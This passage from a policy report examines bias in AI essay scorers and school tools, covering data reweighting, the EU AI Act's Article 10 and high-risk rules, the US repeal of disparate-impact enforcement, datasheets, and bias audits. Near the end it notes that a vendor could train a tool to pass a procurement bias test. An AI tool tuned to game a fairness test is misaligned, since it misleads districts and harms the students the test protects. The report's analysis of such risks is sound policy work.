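The evidence for reducing bias is strongest for high-scoring English learners, because two teams using different methods reduced the under-scoring of this group without losing accuracy. Neither team showed a benefit for English learners with average or low scores. For gender, a mixed-gender training set is a sensible default, but the evidence for it comes from short science answers and does not show whether the benefit comes from the variety of the training data or the amount.

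Adding or reweighting essays can do little to reduce income bias. About 46% of the PERSUADE essays with income information are by low-income students, so giving the two income groups equal weight would multiply low-income students' errors by 1.08 and the others' by 0.93. Income bias in a scorer is more likely to come from the raters' scores or the choice of model than from a shortage of examples. Students with disabilities are a smaller group, and Ch'ng and Chua suggest that more examples would help. Their scorer already gave extra weight to rare scores, but not to rare groups, and the difference by disability remained.

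Native American students are the hardest group to represent, with only 68 essays in PERSUADE's training set compared with 7,012 by White students. Giving the six racial categories equal influence would require a weight of about 38 for each Native American essay and 0.37 for each White one, so the scorer would rely on 68 essays to represent a whole population. Rewriting other students' essays to sound Native American would risk adding the stereotypes that the collection should help to detect. The collection needs more real essays by Native American students, which schools may already hold but can share only under the rules that protect student records.

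## What US and EU rules ask of training data

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to examine the training data of "high-risk" AI systems for bias, and several educational uses count as high-risk. The United States has no comparable federal rule. Its civil rights laws bar schools that receive federal money from discriminating, whatever software they use. But in 2026 the Education Department narrowed what it will treat as discrimination and withdrew its guidance on AI.

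### Which school tools the AI Act covers

The EU AI Act lists four educational uses as high-risk: admitting students or assigning them to schools, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education a student should receive, and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests. For learning outcomes, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, mainly distinguish summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification and is high-risk, from formative evaluation, which helps a student improve along the way and is not.

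| Tool | Status in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grader whose marks count toward a final grade | High-risk | It affects the student's record |
| Learning assistant whose end-of-unit reports inform the teacher's grades | High-risk | Its feedback also feeds into a grade |
| Tool that recommends beginner or advanced classes, or a special education placement | High-risk | It assesses the level of education |
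| Tutor that adjusts difficulty and gives feedback | Outside | It makes no final decision |
| Language app that a student chooses to use | Outside | It leads to no recognized credential |
| Program that averages a year's marks | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task |

A company can't take an AI grader off the list just by having a teacher approve each mark, because the classification depends on the tool's intended purpose.

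Most of the tools in which researchers have found bias would therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, including those that comment on drafts, explain mathematics or write stories for a class. Tools that write behaviour plans do not clearly fit any of the four uses, although the rules would cover a tool that decided how much support a student with special needs receives.

The Commission's draft exempts adaptive tutoring systems because they "generally do not make final decisions" about a student's path. But a tutor that gives low-income students slightly simpler explanations every week could affect their path without making any identifiable decision. The draft is also not quite consistent, since it lists recommending remedial modules as one use of an evaluation of learning outcomes but exempts adaptive systems, which do much the same thing.

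### What Article 10 asks of a dataset

Article 10 of the Act applies to the data that a company uses to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page calls for datasets that are relevant, representative and free of errors. The legal text, which the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces, is less strict, requiring data that are "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The company must also examine the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, act against any it finds, and identify gaps in the data. Another paragraph, which *Article 10 Data and data governance* reprints, requires the data to reflect the setting where the system will be used. For example, a collection of American persuasive essays such as PERSUADE would be a weak basis for grading history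 exams in Ireland.

Representative data can still contain label bias, so the examination has to cover the raters' marks as well as the mix of writers.

The Act covers more kinds of bias than American law on race in schools. Görge and colleagues link Article 10 to the protected grounds in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include language, social origin and property as well as sex, race and disability. First language and family income produced some of the largest gaps in the tests of tutors and counselling, and American federal civil rights law does not treat income as a protected ground.

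The Act sets no threshold for "sufficiently", so a company cannot tell from it whether 141 essays by Native American students are enough. Görge and colleagues complain that standards and codes of practice offer little concrete guidance on finding bias in text, as opposed to tables of data.

Companies that build a grader on someone else's model do not have its pretraining corpus. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the grader's maker and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier will provide, but does not specify that the supplier must give access to its corpus. In practice, the grader's maker may be able to examine only the essays it added itself.

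### Later duties, and an earlier permission

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, including education, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the EU market by then are exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. The regulation does not specify whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. For tools that switch models as often as MagicSchool does, the answer could determine whether the duties ever apply.

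One part of the reform came into effect early. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The new Article 4a lets companies use such data to find and correct bias, under these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The company limits reuse of the data, protects it with measures such as pseudonyms, and restricts and records access.
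- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
- The company records why it needed the data.

The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The regulation extends it to organizations that use those systems and to other AI systems. The maker of an AI tutor may therefore now use real students' data to check for ethnic bias, but the article does not require it to. In January, Europe's data protection authorities had urged lawmakers to allow this only where strictly necessary and within clear limits, according to the National Law Review.

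### Disparate impact and its repeal

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color or national origin. Until July 2026, the Education Department also enforced a rule against disparate impact. The New Jersey School Boards Association's *U.S. Department of Education Rescinds Title VI Regulations* explains that a policy that is neutral on its face can have a disparate impact if it affects one group of students worse than others, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

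Suppose a district uses an automated essay scorer to choose students for an honors class. The scorer has no data on race but gives lower marks to essays in African American English, and 30% of white students qualify compared with 15% of Black students. Under the old rule, the department could investigate, and the district would have had to show that the scorer was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative was available, such as a scorer with a separate mark for grammar. Under the new rule, the department will act only on evidence that the district meant to discriminate.

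The change took effect on 24 July 2026. The U.S. Department of Education argues in *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) that it brings the rules into line with the original meaning of Title VI, avoids constitutional problems and lowers costs. The legal argument has some support. The Supreme Court called it "beyond dispute" in 2001 that Title VI itself covers only intentional discrimination, according to *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026). The same ruling ended private lawsuits over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to the federal government.

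The department's practical argument is that the rule pushed schools toward racial balancing by letting demographic data alone establish a violation. This overstates how the rule worked. Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026), a law firm's advice to colleges, describes unequal results as the start of an investigation in which the institution could defend its policy. Catherine Lhamon, who led the department's civil rights office under Obama and Biden, told Walsh and Sawchuk that some investigations found no unjustified impact. Still, it is harder to rule out that schools may have adjusted their discipline figures to avoid an investigation.

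Sixty civil rights and education organizations condemned the repeal in a joint statement (National Center for Youth Law, *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule*, 2026). Critics also object that the department skipped the usual public comment period, relying on an exemption for rules about grants. Nixon Peabody expects a court challenge.

The objection most relevant to software came from Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. He told Walsh and Sawchuk that the rule influenced districts even when nobody enforced it, because they wrote policies with possible liability in mind. A district that once asked a vendor for results by race to limit that risk now has less reason to ask.

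### The withdrawn guidance on AI

In November 2024, the department's civil rights office explained how schools' use of AI could discriminate against minority and transgender students and lead to a federal investigation. An executive order by President Biden had required the guidance, according to *Biden admin warns AI in schools may exhibit racial bias* (Schemmel, 2024). Such guidance interprets existing law and does not create new duties.

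The Education Department withdrew its AI guidance on 3 December 2026, as Klein reported. The guidance was one of 118 documents, the oldest from 1979, that the department called "outdated, inconsistent or unnecessary". *ED Rescinds ‘Outdated’ Guidance Docs* (Knott, 2026) quotes Education Secretary Linda McMahon's argument that the backlog burdened the public and used up the department's resources. McMahon also said the change would return decisions to state and local leaders. These reasons concern the documents in general and do not identify an error in the AI guidance.

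Another of the rescinded documents may matter as much for bias testing. It explained that Title VI permits schools to investigate racial disparities, according to *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (Modan, 2026). The department now calls the document "intentionally misleading". Withdrawing it does not make such investigations illegal, but a cautious district lawyer may advise against them.

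### What still binds American schools

Title VI still forbids intentional discrimination, and schools must still keep compliance data and give it to the department on request. Nixon Peabody notes that states including California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts may prohibit unequal effects under their own laws. The July rule changed only the Title VI regulations. Separate federal laws cover discrimination based on sex or disability, and the Equal Educational Opportunities Act requires schools to help students overcome language barriers.

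The distinction between intent and effect corresponds closely to two ways of testing AI tools. If a paired-prompt test shows that a behaviour plan changes with the student's race, the tool has taken race into account, which the department opposes. In 2026 it sent schools a letter emphasizing that they may not consider race in their discipline policies (Ma, 2026, *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools*). Whether a school "intends" what its software does is an open legal question, but a school that knew of such a difference and kept using the tool would be in a weaker position.

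Comparing real students' results by race can reveal a scorer that penalizes dialect, which a test with stated labels would miss. But Ma reports that the administration regards this kind of analysis as a form of racial discrimination. The repeal therefore discourages tests for implicit cues, where newer models still show large biases, more than it discourages tests for explicit labels.

### Documents that describe a dataset

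Buyers and regulators can't judge a dataset without knowing what is in it, so researchers have proposed several standard documents to describe datasets. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the datasheet, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components, and Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, which concentrates on language and on the people who produced and labelled it. The newer data bias profile, designed with the AI Act in mind, adds measurements of specific biases, including under-representation, label bias and proxies, which are features that indirectly reveal a person's group.

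For an invented set of 5,000 student essays, the three might contain entries like these:

| Document | What it records | Entry for the essays |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, suitable uses, upkeep | Three districts supplied the essays for training a scorer. The team removed essays under 150 words, which excluded many beginners in English. Do not use for class placement. |
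| Data statement | Language varieties, writers, annotators, situation | 9% of writers are English learners and some essays contain African American English. Two of the 20 raters speak it. Students typed for 45 minutes without a spelling checker. |
| Data bias profile | Measured biases | Raters gave dialect versions of 200 essays 0.4 points less than standard versions. A program can identify English learners from the text 80% of the time. |

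From the datasheet, a school with many new arrivals would learn that the scorer's training data includes few essays like theirs. The data statement would give the school reason to question the raters, but it would need the profile to resolve that question. The profile is also the most expensive of the three to produce, because someone has to rewrite 200 essays and have them marked again.

The EU AI Act's list of technical documentation mentions datasheets that describe where the training data came from and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned it. This documentation is for the authorities and the bodies that certify products, so a school that wants to read it would have to ask for it in the contract. Its accuracy also depends on the honesty of the company that writes it, and a datasheet for the essays used to train a grading tool doesn't describe the language model the tool is built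 on.

### A bias test before the contract

Shauna Knox proposed in The Hechinger Report in September 2026 that no AI tool should get a school contract until it has passed a bias test. A district could require this through its purchasing rules without a new law. The test would also cover the AI tutors and feedback tools that the EU's high-risk rules leave out. Because it would examine the tool's answers, it could detect bias from post-training or hidden instructions as well as from training data.

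The outcome would depend on how the district defined a pass. If a tool passed whenever the test found no statistically significant gap, vendors would have a reason to run small tests. A stricter rule would require vendors to show that any gap is small, for example by having the whole 95% confidence interval lie within 10 percentage points of zero. The table applies both rules to the biased tool from the earlier example (immediate consequences in 30% of one group's plans and 50% of the other's) and to a fair tool (40% for both).

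| Plans per group | Biased tool passes the "no significant gap" rule | Fair tool passes the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% | 0% |
| 200 | 1% | 6% |
| 700 | almost never | 94% |

The stricter rule would reject every tool, including the fair one, until its vendor generated enough plans. Software can write 700 plans cheaply, but people have to check at least a sample of the scoring, and that cost would burden a small company more than Google. A state or a group of districts could spread the cost by running a shared test.

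A vendor could also train its tool to pass the test, so the district would need to vary the cues and keep some prompts secret. The contract would have to require a new test each time the model changes.

### Checking for bias without knowing who the students are

Privacy rules encourage schools and companies to collect as little data as possible about children, but a company cannot tell whether its grader treats English learners fairly unless it knows which students they are. In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets a school share records with a vendor that works under its control, but the vendor may use them only for that work. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires parental consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. Neither law includes a specific permission for bias checks, as Article 4a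 does in the EU.

Read literally, Article 4a's ban on access by other parties would keep the sensitive data from an outside auditor, who would be more credible than the company. The duty to delete the data once the company has corrected the bias is also a poor fit for tools that need retesting after every update.

Paired prompts avoid most of this conflict because their students are invented, and Article 4a requires companies to try invented data before using real records. The prompts work well for testing how a tool responds to labels and names, but less well for finding a scorer's errors on real essays, because imitated dialect can be a caricature.

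For real essays, the school could match scores to the student records it already has. The company would return each essay's score under a code number, and the school would compare the scores with teachers' marks and report only the average error for each group. The company would never learn any student's race or disability, and the school would collect nothing new.

If a scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, detecting a gap of 0.3 points between two groups 80% of the time takes about 110 students in each group. Few schools have 110 English learners in one grade, and an average based on three or four students could reveal an individual's marks. Districts or states would therefore have to pool their results and agree on common assignments and a common definition of an English learner.
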